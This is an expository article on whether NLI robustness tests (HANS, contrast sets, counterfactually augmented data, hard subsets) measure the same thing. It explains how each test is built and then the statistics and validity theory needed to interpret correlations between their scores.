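# Do HANS and Contrast Sets Measure the Same Robustness? Correlations Between Robustness Metrics and the Evaluation of Training Methods

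## What HANS, contrast sets and ordinary test sets each ask of a model

Robustness tests in natural language processing check whether a language model solves a task for the right reasons or relies on a regularity in its training data that usually gives the right answer. Researchers built several of the best-known tests between 2018 and 2020, many of them for natural language inference, using very different methods. HANS consists of sentences generated from templates. Contrast sets are existing test items to which experts have made small edits. Hard subsets are the part of an ordinary test set on which a known shortcut fails.

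*Does Self-Rationalization Improve Robustness to Spurious Correlations?* (2022) later studied models that learn to give reasons for their predictions. It measured their reliance on shortcuts with both hand-annotated challenge sets and difficult parts of the original test sets. The method's effects on HANS and on a set of hand-edited examples correlated at only 0.27, so scores of this kind may not be interchangeable. Whether they are depends largely on what each test contains and how researchers score it.

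### The task and its ordinary test sets

Natural language inference (NLI) is the task of deciding whether one sentence (the premise) entails a second sentence (the hypothesis), contradicts it or does neither. Given the premise "A soccer game with multiple males playing", the hypothesis "Some men are playing a sport" is labeled entailment, because soccer is a sport and the males are presumably men. "The men are asleep" would be labeled contradiction, and "The men are playing for a trophy" would be labeled neutral because it may or may not be true.

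The soccer pair comes from SNLI, the Stanford Natural Language Inference corpus, introduced in *A large annotated corpus for learning natural language inference* (Bowman, Angeli and colleagues, 2015). Crowd workers saw a photo's caption, but not the photo, and wrote three new captions: one definitely true of the scene, one that might be true and one definitely false. The original caption became the premise and the new ones the hypotheses, so the three labels are almost equally common. SNLI has 570,152 pairs, including 10,000 for development and 10,000 for testing. Four other workers also labeled each of these held-out pairs, and a pair counted only if at least three of its five labels agreed.

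Photo captions are short and describe visible scenes, so Williams, Nangia and Bowman (2017), in *A Broad-Coverage Challenge Corpus for Sentence Understanding through Inference*, repeated the procedure with ten genres of American English, including fiction, travel guides, government documents and telephone conversations. The resulting dataset, MultiNLI (MNLI), has 433,000 pairs. Its training data covers only five of the genres. Half of the test items, called "matched", come from those five genres, and the "mismatched" half comes from the other five.

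In-domain accuracy is accuracy on held-out examples from the same source as the training data. For a model trained on SNLI, these are the SNLI test set, and for a model trained on MNLI, they are the matched half of the MNLI evaluation data. Always predicting the most frequent label gives 34.3% on the former and 36.5% on the latter. Because the crowd workers had the same habits when they wrote the training and test pairs, a model that has learned those habits instead of the task will still do well on both.

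### How word overlap comes to predict "entailment"

A correlation between an input feature and the label is spurious if it holds in the training data but the feature is not a valid reason for the label. *Learning the Difference that Makes a Difference with Counterfactually-Augmented Data* (Kaushik, Hovy and Lipton, 2019) gives a causal definition, in which a feature is spurious if intervening on it would not change which label applies. The distinction matters because ordinary training rewards a model for using any feature that predicts the label, whether or not the feature is valid.

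Word overlap between premise and hypothesis is such a feature, because a worker who needs a sentence that is definitely true can take the caption and delete a few words. *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data* (Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues, 2018) found evidence of this in SNLI. Every word of the hypothesis also occurs in the premise in 8.8% of entailment pairs, compared with 0.2% of neutral and contradiction pairs. Few pairs have complete overlap, but since each label covers about a third of the data, a pair that does is an entailment pair with a probability of roughly 8.8 / (8.8 + 0.2 + 0.2), or 96%.

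MNLI shows the same pattern. *Increasing Robustness to Spurious Correlations using Forgettable Examples* (Yaghoobzadeh, Mehri and colleagues, 2019) measured overlap as the number of words the two sentences share, divided by the number of different words in both together. The average was 0.33 for entailment pairs and 0.22 for the rest. The contrast is sharper among pairs where every word of the hypothesis occurs in the premise. *Right for the Wrong Reasons* (McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen, 2019) counted 2,158 such pairs in the MNLI training set that are labelled entailment and 261 that are not, so a model that always answers "entailment" for these pairs is right 89% of the time. The 261 exceptions make up less than 0.1% of the 392,702 training pairs, so a model loses very little by getting them wrong. Of these exceptions, 133 have a negation in the premise that is missing from the hypothesis ("I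 don't care", "I care"), and a model can handle those with a second shortcut about negation while keeping the first.

The rule is still invalid. "The judge was paid by the actor" entails "The actor paid the judge", but "The actor was paid by the judge" contains exactly the same words and does not entail it.

### HANS

McCoy and colleagues built HANS (Heuristic Analysis for NLI Systems) to test for this kind of failure. It is a challenge set, designed so that a model that relies on a particular shortcut will fail. HANS targets three related shortcuts, which McCoy and colleagues call heuristics.

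- The lexical overlap heuristic assumes that a premise entails any hypothesis made up of its words. It wrongly infers "The doctor paid the actor" from "The doctor was paid by the actor".
- The subsequence heuristic assumes that a premise entails any unbroken stretch of its words. It wrongly infers "The actor danced" from "The doctor near the actor danced".
- The constituent heuristic assumes that a premise entails every complete phrase in its parse tree. It wrongly infers "The artist slept" from "If the artist slept, the actor ran".

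The constituent heuristic is a special case of the subsequence heuristic, which is a special case of the lexical overlap heuristic, since a constituent is also a subsequence and a subsequence consists of words from the premise. But McCoy and colleagues built HANS so that no lexical overlap item is also a subsequence item and no subsequence item is also a constituent item.

HANS has ten templates for each of its three heuristics, five on which the heuristic gives the right answer and five on which it gives the wrong one. A template is a sentence frame with slots, such as "The [noun] [preposition] the [noun] [verb]" paired with "The [second noun] [verb]". A program filled each template 1,000 times from a small vocabulary, producing 30,000 items. Nearly every noun in the vocabulary is a plausible subject for every verb, so a model cannot find the answer by ruling out implausible events, such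 as a book reading a student. Every verb also occurs at least 50 times in the MNLI training data in each construction that the templates require.

HANS has only two labels, entailment and non-entailment. McCoy and colleagues merged neutral and contradiction because the difference between them is often unclear for such sentences. For example, "The actor was helped by the judge" leaves open whether the actor also helped the judge, which suggests neutral, but a reader would normally infer that he did not, which suggests contradiction. A model trained on MNLI still predicts one of three labels, so a top prediction of either neutral or contradiction counts as non-entailment. McCoy and colleagues got similar results when they added the two probabilities together and when they trained on merged labels from the start. Because of the merger, HANS scores do not reflect confusion between neutral and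 contradiction, which lowers a model's score on SNLI and MNLI.

The balance of the templates fixes the floor of the test. Of the 30,000 items, 15,000 have the label entailment and 15,000 have the label non-entailment. A model that answers "entailment" every time gets all of the first group right and none of the second:

(15,000 + 0) / 30,000 = 50%.

A model that always answers "entailment" scores 100% on the entailed half of HANS, 0% on the other half and 50% overall. A coin toss also scores 50% overall, with 50% on each half. Any model that ignores the sentences and answers "entailment" with probability q scores q on the entailed half and 1 − q on the other, which averages to 50% for every q.

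An overall HANS score is therefore hard to interpret without the scores on its two halves. A score of 60% could mean 100% on the entailment half and 20% on the non-entailment half, in which case the model still relies largely on the heuristics. It could also mean 60% on both, in which case the model makes many errors but not in the direction the heuristics predict. A training method that only made a model less likely to answer "entailment" would lower the first score and raise the second, perhaps with no change in the total. Published figures also differ in what they average. Yaghoobzadeh and colleagues reported accuracy over the whole set. Huang, Liu and Bowman (2020), in *Counterfactually-Augmented SNLI Training Data Does Not Yield Better Generalization Than Unaugmented Data*, mention accuracy "consistently below 3%". That figure almost certainly excludes the entailment half, where a model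 that always answers "entailment" is always right.

HANS is hard to some extent, even for people. Crowd workers got 76% of a sample right, while three linguists averaged 97%. Some templates produce sentences that people also misread, such as "Before the actor moved the doctor arrived", which does not entail that the actor moved the doctor. But the crowd workers' errors were spread evenly across the two labels (75% right on entailment, 77% on non-entailment). An imbalance in a model's errors between the two labels is stronger evidence that it uses a heuristic than the number of errors is.

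HANS also tests for only one of the errors that reliance on word overlap can cause, which is accepting invalid entailments. Naik and colleagues had tested for the opposite error in 2018. According to McCoy and colleagues, the 2018 study appended the phrase "and true is true" to MNLI hypotheses, which lowers the overlap without changing the label. A model that depends on overlap would tend to reject valid entailments on that test. A model with a general leaning towards "entailment" would therefore do badly on HANS and rather well on the entailed items of the other test.

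### Contrast sets

HANS consists of sentences invented to expose a suspected shortcut, whereas a contrast set is made by editing existing test items. Gardner, Basmova and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluating Models' Local Decision Boundaries via Contrast Sets*, proposed that the people who know a dataset best, ideally those who created it, should edit items from its test set in small but meaningful ways that usually change the correct label. The edits should preserve any incidental cues in the original. A model that relies on those cues will then give the same answer before and after the edit, so if the correct label has changed, at least one answer will be wrong.

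One example of a contrast set comes from NLVR2, a dataset in which a model classifies a sentence about two photos as true or false. The original sentence, which is true, describes two chow dogs of similar colour and pose, face to face in one image. In separate edits, the editors changed the dogs to cats, the number of dogs from two to three, and the similar colours to different ones, each of which makes the sentence false. They could also keep the sentence and replace a photo instead.

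To define a contrast set formally, let x be a test item, d a measure of the distance between inputs and ε a small number. The local decision boundary around x is the set of all inputs x′ with d(x, x′) < ε, each with its correct label y′. A contrast set is any sample from that set, typically one in which y′ differs from the label of x. In practice nobody computes d. Instead, experts judge what counts as a small change and choose which phenomena to vary.

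Gardner and colleagues kept models out of the editing process so that the items would not reflect the quirks of one system. Contrast sets differ in this way from adversarial examples, which an attacker creates by looking for changes that alter a model's answer but not the correct label. For most datasets, an edit took one to three minutes, or 17 to 50 hours for 1,000 items. Gardner and colleagues covered ten datasets, from film reviews to syntactic parsing, but did not include SNLI or MNLI.

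Researchers can score a contrast set by plain accuracy on the edited items. The stricter measure is contrast consistency, the share of sets in which a model gets every item right, the original included. Suppose that a model is right on 80% of items, that its errors are independent of one another and that each set has four items, as the chow dog sentence and its three edits do. The chance that all four answers are right is

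0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.41.

An accuracy of 80% thus becomes a consistency of 41%. With two items per set, consistency would be 64%, so figures from sets of different sizes are not comparable.

The model's errors need not be independent. If they all fell in the same sets, consistency would equal accuracy, at 80%. If no set had more than one, 80% of the sets would contain an error and consistency would drop to 20%. A shortcut moves consistency towards the lower figure, because a model that gives the same answer to an original and to its edited partner with a different label always gets exactly one of them wrong. In the parsing data, for example, the task was to decide whether a phrase such as "with great urgency" belongs to the verb or the noun before it, and each set had one original and one edited sentence. The parser was right on 64.7% of the originals and 46.0% of the edited versions.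 With independent errors, it would have been right on both in about 30% of the pairs, but it managed this in only 17.3%. Gardner and colleagues concluded that the parser has a fixed preference for one attachment, given the words before the phrase, and hardly reacts to the phrase itself.

Consistency also lacks the kind of floor that HANS has, because a model that always gives the same answer scores 0% on any collection in which every set contains at least two labels.

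Shortcuts do not explain every point a model loses on a contrast set. For DROP, a reading comprehension dataset about numbers in paragraphs, the editors sometimes added reasoning steps to a question, which may simply make it harder. The researchers tested themselves on four other datasets, and their scores fell by 0.4 to 6.8 points from original to edited items. Contrast sets can show that a model's decision boundary is wrong, but a good score does not confirm that it is right, because the editors cannot cover every input near the original. Gardner and colleagues say challenge sets have the same limit.

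### Counterfactually augmented data

Counterfactually augmented data (CAD) slightly predates contrast sets and is their closest equivalent for NLI. Kaushik and colleagues asked crowd workers to revise SNLI pairs to fit each of the two labels that the pair did not have. The workers could change only the hypothesis in one task and only the premise in another, and they were to avoid unnecessary changes. For example, given the premise "Students are inside of a lecture hall", a worker changed the entailed hypothesis "Students are indoors" to "Students are on the soccer field", which contradicts the premise.

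Every original pair yields four revised ones. Three other workers then checked the label of each pair, and the researchers settled any disagreements. The test portion has 1,600 revised pairs, half with a new premise and half with a new hypothesis. It keeps all three NLI labels, and the most frequent covers 34.6% of the pairs. The score is plain accuracy. CAD's training portion is larger, at 6,664 revised pairs, because its makers mainly wanted to train models that depend less on spurious correlations.

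CAD was designed mainly to stop models from guessing the label from the hypothesis alone. Its two halves do this to very different degrees. Where the worker changed the premise, the hypothesis stays the same but the label changes, so any cue in the hypothesis still points to the old label, which is now wrong. Where the worker rewrote the hypothesis, the new wording can carry new cues. A classifier that Kaushik and colleagues trained on SNLI hypotheses alone got only 15.4% of the examples with changed premises right, but 53.2% of those with rewritten hypotheses.

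The design does not hold word overlap fixed. In one published example, the premise describes an elderly woman in a crowd pushing a wheelchair, and the hypothesis is "There is an elderly woman in a crowd". The worker changed "woman" in the premise to "person", which turns entailment into neutral but also removes a word that the two sentences shared. A model that relied on overlap alone would therefore shift away from "entailment", which is the right direction. HANS does not help such a model in this way, because every item has complete overlap, whatever its label.

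CAD and contrast sets are closely related but not the same. Crowd workers make CAD by editing examples to fit a target label, while specialists make contrast sets with a list of phenomena in mind. Contrast sets are used only for evaluation and have their own measure, consistency. Gardner and colleagues evidently thought the difference might matter, since they built their film-review contrast sets from the same reviews that Kaushik and colleagues had used, to compare expert edits with crowd edits. Huang and colleagues also distinguish the two by who did the editing and for what purpose. The best-known correlation with HANS, 0.27, was based on CAD derived from SNLI, and a contrast set in Gardner and colleagues' sense could have given a different number.

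### Hard subsets

A hard subset is the part of an ordinary test set on which a known shortcut gives the wrong answer. Of these tests, it takes the least work to build because it needs no new sentences. Gururangan and colleagues trained a simple text classifier to predict the label from the hypothesis alone. It was right on 67% of the SNLI test set and about 54% of the matched MNLI test set, far above the roughly one third expected from always choosing the most frequent label. The cues were often single words, such as "nobody" and "sleeping" for contradiction and "outdoors" for entailment. Gururangan and colleagues called the items the classifier got right easy and the rest hard, which makes the hard subset about a third of the SNLI test set and just under half of the matched MNLI test set.

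*HypoNLI* (2020) defined easy and hard items differently, using word patterns in the hypothesis that strongly indicate one label. An item is easy if its label agrees with the patterns and hard if it conflicts with them. In one hard example, the hypothesis mentions a gentleman with "no chest hair". The word "no" appears with the contradiction label 82.7% of the time, but the premise describes a bare-chested man and the label is entailment. Hard items under this definition contain a cue for the wrong label, but the classifier's errors may also include items with no strong cue, so two hard subsets of the same test set need not contain the same items.

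Because these items come from the original test set, they have the same style, topics and three labels as the training data. Accuracy on a hard subset is therefore more closely related to in-domain accuracy than accuracy on HANS is, and the subset's items already count towards the in-domain score. A hard subset still contains shortcuts. Gururangan and colleagues warn that removing the contradictions containing "no" creates a new cue, because the word will then mostly occur with the other two labels. They also sorted items by the hypothesis alone, so a hard item can still have high word overlap and be labelled entailment, in which case the shortcut that HANS penalises gives the right answer.

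| Test | Author of the items | Source of the text | Shortcut targeted | Labels | Chance level |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SNLI and MNLI test sets | Crowd workers (Bowman and colleagues; Williams and colleagues) | Photo captions (SNLI); ten genres (MNLI) | None | Three | 34.3% for SNLI and 36.5% for matched MNLI, always giving the most frequent label |
| HANS | McCoy and colleagues, with templates | Generated sentences | Word overlap, in three forms | Two | 50% overall; 100% and 0% on the two halves if the answer is always "entailment" |
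| Contrast sets | Experts on each dataset (Gardner and colleagues) | Test items from ten datasets, neither SNLI nor MNLI | Any cue that survives a small edit | Depends on the dataset | Depends on the dataset; consistency is 0% for a constant answer if labels differ within each set |
| CAD for NLI | Crowd workers (Kaushik and colleagues) | SNLI pairs with a revised premise or hypothesis | Mainly cues in the hypothesis | Three | 34.6%, always giving the most frequent label |
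| Hard subsets | Crowd workers; a classifier selects the items (Gururangan and colleagues) | SNLI and MNLI test items, unchanged | Cues in the hypothesis | Three | About 33% for a random guess; 0% for the classifier that made the selection |

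## What a correlation between two metrics can and cannot show

HANS, contrast sets, CAD and hard subsets differ in the source of their sentences, their labels and the shortcuts they target. They could still measure the same property, just as mercury and digital thermometers both measure temperature. The usual check is a correlation coefficient, a number between −1 and 1 that summarises how closely two lists of paired scores vary together. A low value can mean that two metrics measure different properties, and a high value that they measure the same one, but both results have other common explanations.

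### Pearson, Spearman and Kendall

Let x and y be the scores of one unit, such as a trained model, on two tests, and let x̄ and ȳ be the averages over all units. Pearson's correlation is

r = Σ(x − x̄)(y − ȳ) / √[Σ(x − x̄)² × Σ(y − ȳ)²].

It equals 1 if the points lie exactly on a rising straight line and −1 if they lie on a falling one. Spearman's correlation is the same formula applied to ranks instead of scores, so it equals 1 whenever both tests put the units in the same order. Kendall's τ compares the units two at a time. If both tests order C of the pairs the same way and D of the pairs in opposite ways, and there are n units,

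τ = (C − D) / [n(n − 1)/2].

The three can disagree sharply on the same data. *The Validity of Evaluation Results* (Sun, Williams and Hupkes, 2023) studied compositional generalization, the ability to handle new combinations of familiar words and structures. In one of its datasets, COGS, models translate English sentences into logical formulas. COGS has an ordinary test set and a test set of new combinations. Six modelling approaches got the following percentages right.

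| Modelling approach | Ordinary test set | New combinations |
|---|---|---|
| Neural-BTG | 68.8 | 2.8 |
| Bidirectional LSTM | 99.1 | 14.8 |
| Unidirectional LSTM | 99.3 | 21.3 |
| Transformer | 99.5 | 56.1 |
| BART | 99.7 | 78.6 |
| T5 | 99.7 | 82.9 |

Apart from one tie, the two columns are in the same order, so Spearman's correlation is 0.99 and Kendall's is 0.93. Pearson's is 0.58, because no straight line fits the points well. Five of the approaches span 0.6 points on the ordinary test set and 68 points on the new combinations, while Neural-BTG is 30 points behind the rest on the ordinary test set. Without Neural-BTG, Pearson's correlation rises to 0.98.

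Pearson's correlation misses relations that are regular but curved, and a single unusual unit can change it a great deal. Rank correlations avoid both problems by ignoring the size of the gaps between scores. But they therefore count a lead of 0.2 points, which another training run might reverse, as much as a lead of 30 points.

All three coefficients ignore the average level of the scores and describe only the variation around it, so they cannot show whether a training method improves both metrics. The training effect of a method on a metric is the score of a model trained with the method minus the score of its baseline, and an evaluation setting is one combination of model, model size and amount of training data. Suppose that in three settings a method adds 8, 10 and 12 points on HANS and 3, 2 and 1 points on CAD. It helps on both tests in every setting, yet the correlation between its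 effects is −1, because it helps less on CAD in the settings where it helps more on HANS. If the CAD effects were −3, −2 and −1 instead, the correlation would be +1, although the method lowers the CAD score in every setting.

### The units of a correlation

The correlation between HANS and CAD depends on the set of units it is computed over, and it can be strong over one set and weak over another. In an invented example, three models have average scores of 60, 70 and 80 on one test and 55, 65 and 75 on the other. Researchers train each model three times with different random seeds, the numbers that fix chance elements of training such as the order of the examples. For every model, one run scores 2 points above the model's average on the first test and 2 below its average on the second, one run matches both averages, and one scores 2 below on the first test and 2 above on the second. The correlation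 is 0.92 over all nine runs but −1 over the three runs of any one model.

Both correlations are correct, but what each can show depends on what varies between the units compared. The models differ in ways that raise or lower both scores together, perhaps in how much text they were pretrained on, while seeds that score higher on one metric tend to score lower on the other.

| Units | What varies | Question the correlation answers |
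|---|---|---|
| Training effects of one method | Model, model size and amount of data | Where the method helps more on one test, does it also help more on the other? |
| Random seeds of one model | Chance elements of training | Do runs that happen to do well on one test also do well on the other? |
| Successive checkpoints of one run | Amount of training so far | Do the two scores rise and fall together during training? |
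| Different models | Architecture, pretraining, size and much else | Do models that do better on one test also do better on the other? |

Correlations across checkpoints, the saved states of a model during training, require particular care because any two scores that rise steadily will correlate strongly, even if they rise for unrelated reasons. Neighbouring checkpoints also share most of their training, so they are not independent observations.

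*Do Question Answering Modeling Improvements Hold Across Benchmarks?* (Liu, Lee and colleagues, 2021) distinguishes a system, which is a trained model with fixed parameters, from a modelling approach, which is an architecture together with a training procedure. It defines the concurrence of two benchmarks as the correlation between their scores over a set of modelling approaches, each trained afresh on each benchmark's own training data. High concurrence means that an approach that does well when trained and tested on one benchmark also does well when trained and tested on the other, but a system trained on the first may still do poorly on the second. For example, a system trained only on SQuAD, a dataset of questions about Wikipedia passages, does poorly on other question-answering benchmarks, although SQuAD and several of those benchmarks rank modelling approaches in much the same order.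 A model's HANS and CAD scores usually come from a single system trained on SNLI or MNLI, so their correlation is not a concurrence.

### Noise

Even two perfect tests of one property will correlate weakly if their scores contain a lot of noise. Suppose that each observed score is a true score plus an error and that the errors are independent of the true scores and of each other. The errors then add nothing on average to the covariance of the two tests, which is the numerator of Pearson's formula, but they do increase the variances in the denominator. The reliability of a score is the share of its variance that is not noise, so an observed variance equals the true variance divided by the reliability. Putting this into Pearson's formula gives Spearman's attenuation formula:

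observed correlation = true correlation × √(reliability of x × reliability of y).

With a true correlation of 0.6 and reliabilities of 0.5 and 0.4,

0.6 × √(0.5 × 0.4) = 0.6 × 0.447 = 0.27.

With these reliabilities, even a true correlation of 1 would appear as 0.45. But if both reliabilities were 0.95, an observed 0.27 would correspond to a true correlation of 0.28, and noise would explain almost none of the gap between 0.27 and 1.

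A test's reliability depends on how much the units being compared really differ. For a model that is right on 80% of CAD's 1,600 test pairs, the standard error from the choice of items is √(0.8 × 0.2 / 1,600), or 1 percentage point. If the true scores of different models have a standard deviation of 10 points, the noise variance is 1 and the true variance is 100, so the reliability is 100/101, or 0.99. A training effect is the difference between two such scores, so its noise variance is 2 if their errors are independent. If the true effects vary across settings with a standard deviation of only 1 point, the reliability falls to 1/(1 + 2), or 0.33. In practice, some of this noise cancels out because the two models answer the same items, but random variation between training runs adds other noise. Noise is thus likely to distort a correlation between training effects much more than a correlation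 between the scores of different models on the same two tests.

The simplest way to estimate reliability is to repeat the measurement. Sun and colleagues trained every modelling approach with several seeds and computed the correlation of each test with itself across seeds, which they call self-concurrence. It averaged 0.76, and they treat it as an upper limit on the agreement to expect between different tests. The average concurrence between different tests was 0.22. Using 0.76 as the reliability of both tests gives a corrected figure of 0.22/0.76, or 0.29. This is rough, because the formula is for Pearson's correlation and the study used Kendall's, but noise between seeds accounts for only a small part of the disagreement.

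Dividing by the square root in this way gives unstable estimates when reliabilities are low. *Why many studies of individual differences with inhibition tasks may not localize correlations* reports a simulation based on psychological tests of how well people suppress a habitual response. The true correlation was 0.80, but the corrected estimates ranged from 0.38 to 1.72, even though a correlation cannot exceed 1. The correction is therefore better for judging whether noise could explain a low correlation than for recovering the true value.

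Noise can also raise the correlation if it pushes both metrics in the same direction. If the baseline run in some setting happens to do poorly on both tests, both training effects in that setting will look larger than they are. Researchers can reduce this problem by averaging several baseline runs.

### Restricted range and few units

A test cannot rank models that all get nearly the same score on it. If six models had CAD accuracies of 50, 55, 60, 65, 70 and 75% and HANS accuracies of 50, 50, 50, 55, 65 and 75%, Pearson's correlation over all six would be 0.90. Over the three weakest it would be undefined, because their HANS scores are identical and the formula divides by zero. Real scores would vary a little. If the three weakest models scored 50.3, 49.8 and 50.1% on HANS, the correlation among them would be −0.40, purely by chance. This could realistically happen with HANS because of its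 50% floor.

Liu and colleagues found such a floor in ReCoRD, a benchmark of fill-in-the-blank questions about news. Its creators had removed every question that SAN, a strong earlier system, answered correctly. Modelling approaches weaker than SAN did poorly on the remaining questions, and their ranking on ReCoRD matched their ranking on SQuAD poorly. The two rankings matched well for approaches stronger than SAN. Someone who studied only the weaker approaches might have concluded that the two benchmarks measure different things.

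The same thing happens at the top of the scale. For bAbI, a set of simple artificial tasks, Liu and colleagues chose the version with 900 training examples over the one with 9,000, because with more data nearly every approach solved nearly every task. Even a partial narrowing of the range lowers the correlation. If the correlation is 0.80 over a wide range of models and a researcher keeps only models whose scores on one test have half the original spread, the expected correlation falls to about 0.55, assuming a linear relation with even scatter.

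A small number of units makes any correlation imprecise. Fisher's method gives an interval for it. One transforms r into z = ½ ln[(1 + r)/(1 − r)], which has an approximately normal distribution with a standard error of 1/√(n − 3), and then converts the ends of the interval back. For r = 0.27 and 12 units, z is 0.277 and the standard error is 0.333. The 95% interval for z is 0.277 ± 1.96 × 0.333, or −0.38 to 0.93, and converting back gives

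−0.36 to 0.73 for the correlation.

With twelve units, the true correlation could therefore be moderately negative, zero or fairly strongly positive. With 100 units the interval is 0.08 to 0.44, and narrowing it to roughly 0.1 on either side takes about 330.

Fisher's interval also assumes that the units are independent. Twelve training effects from three sizes of the same model, each with four amounts of data, are not independent, so the true uncertainty is probably larger. For question answering, Liu and colleagues traced the low concurrence of one benchmark, CNN, to two of their 20 approaches, both versions of the same program. They suspected that the program's text processing suited SQuAD too closely.

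### General ability and shared format

Two metrics can correlate strongly without measuring the same robustness. Better language models tend to do better on most tests, even tests that have little in common beyond requiring models to read English. This alone could make HANS and CAD correlate strongly across models of very different quality.

A partial correlation removes the part of both scores that a third variable predicts. The third variable here is in-domain accuracy, z. In effect, one fits a straight line from z to x and another from z to y, and then correlates what is left over. The formula needs only the three ordinary correlations:

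r(xy without z) = [r(xy) − r(xz) × r(yz)] / √[(1 − r(xz)²) × (1 − r(yz)²)].

Take two robustness tests that correlate at 0.80 with each other and at 0.90 and 0.85 with in-domain accuracy. The product 0.90 × 0.85 = 0.765 is the correlation one would expect between them if in-domain accuracy were their only link. The partial correlation is

(0.80 − 0.765) / √(0.19 × 0.2775) = 0.035 / 0.230 = 0.15.

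Almost all of the apparent agreement between the two tests came from differences in the models' general quality. Among models with the same in-domain accuracy, a better score on one test does little to predict the score on the other.

This calculation is fragile because it divides one small number by another. If the correlation between the two tests were 0.84 instead of 0.80, the partial correlation would be 0.33, and if it were 0.76, it would be −0.02. In-domain accuracy is also an imperfect measure of general ability. Suppose that ability is the only thing two tests share and that each correlates with it at 0.90, so that they correlate with each other at 0.81. If in-domain accuracy correlates with ability at 0.80, the partial correlation is still 0.61, although it should be zero. The adjustment can also remove too much, because items in a hard subset already count towards in-domain accuracy,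 and controlling for that accuracy removes some of the variation in the subset's own scores.

This problem is smaller for training effects, because subtracting the baseline removes the quality that the two models share. Some of the problem remains, because a method that makes a model better at the task in general may raise every score, and by more in some settings than in others.

Two tests may also correlate because they use the same method of measurement. Campbell and Fiske (1959), in *Convergent and Discriminant Validation by the Multitrait-Multimethod Matrix*, cite a 1920 finding that ratings of teachers' intelligence correlated at 0.63 with ratings of their voices. It is hard to believe that the qualities themselves are so closely related. In another example, schoolchildren rated their classmates' courtesy and honesty, and the two ratings correlated at 0.74. The courtesy ratings correlated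 at only 0.13 with a word-association test of courtesy. That test had a reliability of just 0.28, but correcting for noise with Spearman's formula raises the correlation only to about 0.27. The children's general opinion of a classmate apparently affected both ratings more than the particular trait did.

Scores on two NLI tests can correlate because the tests share a format. For example, a model's general leaning towards "entailment" will affect its scores similarly on any two tests that merge neutral and contradiction, whatever shortcuts the tests target. *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (Desai, Truong and colleagues, 2026) compared benchmarks for reasoning, comprehension and the refusal of unsafe requests, and found that a shared scoring format predicted agreement better than a shared concept did.

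### Convergent and discriminant validity

Campbell and Fiske proposed comparing correlations with each other instead of judging each one alone. Convergent validity requires tests of the same concept to correlate strongly even if their methods differ. Discriminant validity requires tests of different concepts to correlate less. Both are necessary because a test that correlates with everything does not isolate any one concept.

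Campbell and Fiske proposed checking both at once with a multitrait-multimethod matrix, a table of correlations among tests that measure at least two concepts ("traits"), each by at least two methods. The invented matrix below covers two shortcuts, word overlap and cues in the hypothesis, each tested in two formats, template-built items and hand-edited ones. Reliabilities are in parentheses.

| | Overlap, template | Cue, template | Overlap, edited | Cue, edited |
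|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overlap, template | (0.85) | | | |
| Cue, template | 0.45 | (0.80) | | |
| Overlap, edited | 0.60 | 0.20 | (0.75) | |
| Cue, edited | 0.25 | 0.55 | 0.40 | (0.80) |

Tests of the same shortcut in different formats correlate at 0.60 and 0.55. Campbell and Fiske first require these convergent correlations to be clearly above zero. They should also exceed the correlations between tests that share neither shortcut nor format (0.20 and 0.25) and, more strictly, those between tests that share only a format (0.45 and 0.40). The invented tests meet all three requirements. Compared with tests that share neither, a shared shortcut raises the correlation by 0.35 on average, and a shared format raises it by 0.20. Campbell and Fiske's last requirement, that the traits relate to each other in the same pattern whatever the method, is informative only with at least three traits.

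Now suppose that tests with the same format correlated at 0.70 and tests of the same shortcut at only 0.25. The scores would mostly reflect how well a model handles templates or edited sentences. A researcher with only the two template-built tests would see the 0.70 and might well mistake it for evidence of one general kind of robustness. Campbell and Fiske found that published psychological tests often showed this pattern, and that few studies had reported enough correlations to reveal it.

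HANS uses templates to test for reliance on word overlap, while CAD uses edited sentences to test mainly for reliance on cues in the hypothesis. If each shortcut is a separate trait, the two tests share neither trait nor method, so the correlation of 0.27 between the effects on HANS and on CAD should be low, like the 0.20 and 0.25 in the matrix. It would count against the tests only if both were meant to measure a single trait, robustness, and even then there would be no other correlations to compare it with. A proper check would need tests such as a hand-edited test of word overlap and a template-built test of hypothesis cues.

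Campbell and Fiske list three possible explanations when two tests of the same trait fail to converge: neither test measures the trait, only one does, or the trait is not a single thing. They add that low reliability and a restricted range can distort the whole correlation matrix, so a researcher has to rule these out first.

### Whether robustness causes the scores or consists of them

Requiring tests of one concept to correlate assumes that their results depend on the concept. Bollen and Bauldry call such measures effect indicators in *Three Cs in Measurement Models*. Intelligence is the classic case, because a person's intelligence is supposed to influence their answers to every item on an intelligence test. Indicators that share a cause in this way generally correlate. In the simplest model, the correlation between two indicators is the product of their correlations with the concept,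 so two tests that each correlate at 0.80 with the concept will correlate at 0.64 with each other.

For other concepts, causation runs the opposite way, from the indicators to the concept. Changing jobs, marrying and moving house cause exposure to stress, and Bollen and Bauldry call such events causal indicators. They distinguish these from composite indicators, which a researcher adds up with chosen weights to form an index. Indicators of either kind need not correlate with each other. *A critical review of scoring options for clinical measurement tools* gives the example of socio-economic status, defined as a combination of occupation, education, residence and income. A rise in income raises status without changing education, and the components may correlate positively, negatively or not at all.

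Researchers disagree about whether a measured concept can depend on its indicators. *The Fallacy of the Theoretical Meaning of Formative Constructs* reports that most authors now reject this kind of measurement, while Bollen and Diamantopoulos (2017), who support it in *In Defense of Causal-Formative Indicators*, call theirs a minority view. The dispute matters less for a plain index, which is meant only to summarise its parts. Kruasom (2026), in *Reflective, formative, hybrid, and composite measurement models in social science research*, stresses that correlations cannot show which kind of concept one has. Indicators may correlate because they share a method or a wording, and a sensible index may have components that do not correlate. The choice has to be based on the definition of the concept. A useful test is whether removing an indicator would change what the concept means or only make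 the measurement less precise.

Reliance on a single shortcut fits the common-cause model well. If a model has learned to infer entailment from word overlap, this should lower its score on the non-entailed half of HANS and on any other test where high overlap comes with a label other than entailment. Removing one such test would make the measurement less precise but would not change the concept being measured. Two good tests of overlap reliance should therefore correlate, and a researcher has reason to worry if they do not.

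Robustness to shortcuts in general is harder to classify. Robustness to different shortcuts could have a common cause. For example, better pretraining might make valid features easier to learn, so that a model depends less on every shortcut. But the definition of robustness doesn't require a common cause. A model may give up one shortcut and keep another, or exchange one for another. The negation shortcut, for example, handles about half of MNLI's exceptions to the overlap rule, but a model that uses it could do worse on a hard subset where "no" points to the wrong label. Dropping HANS from a set of robustness tests also changes what the set measures, because it no longer covers resistance to word overlap. As researchers ordinarily use the word, robustness therefore looks more like socio-economic status than like intelligence, and a common cause is a hypothesis that needs its own evidence.

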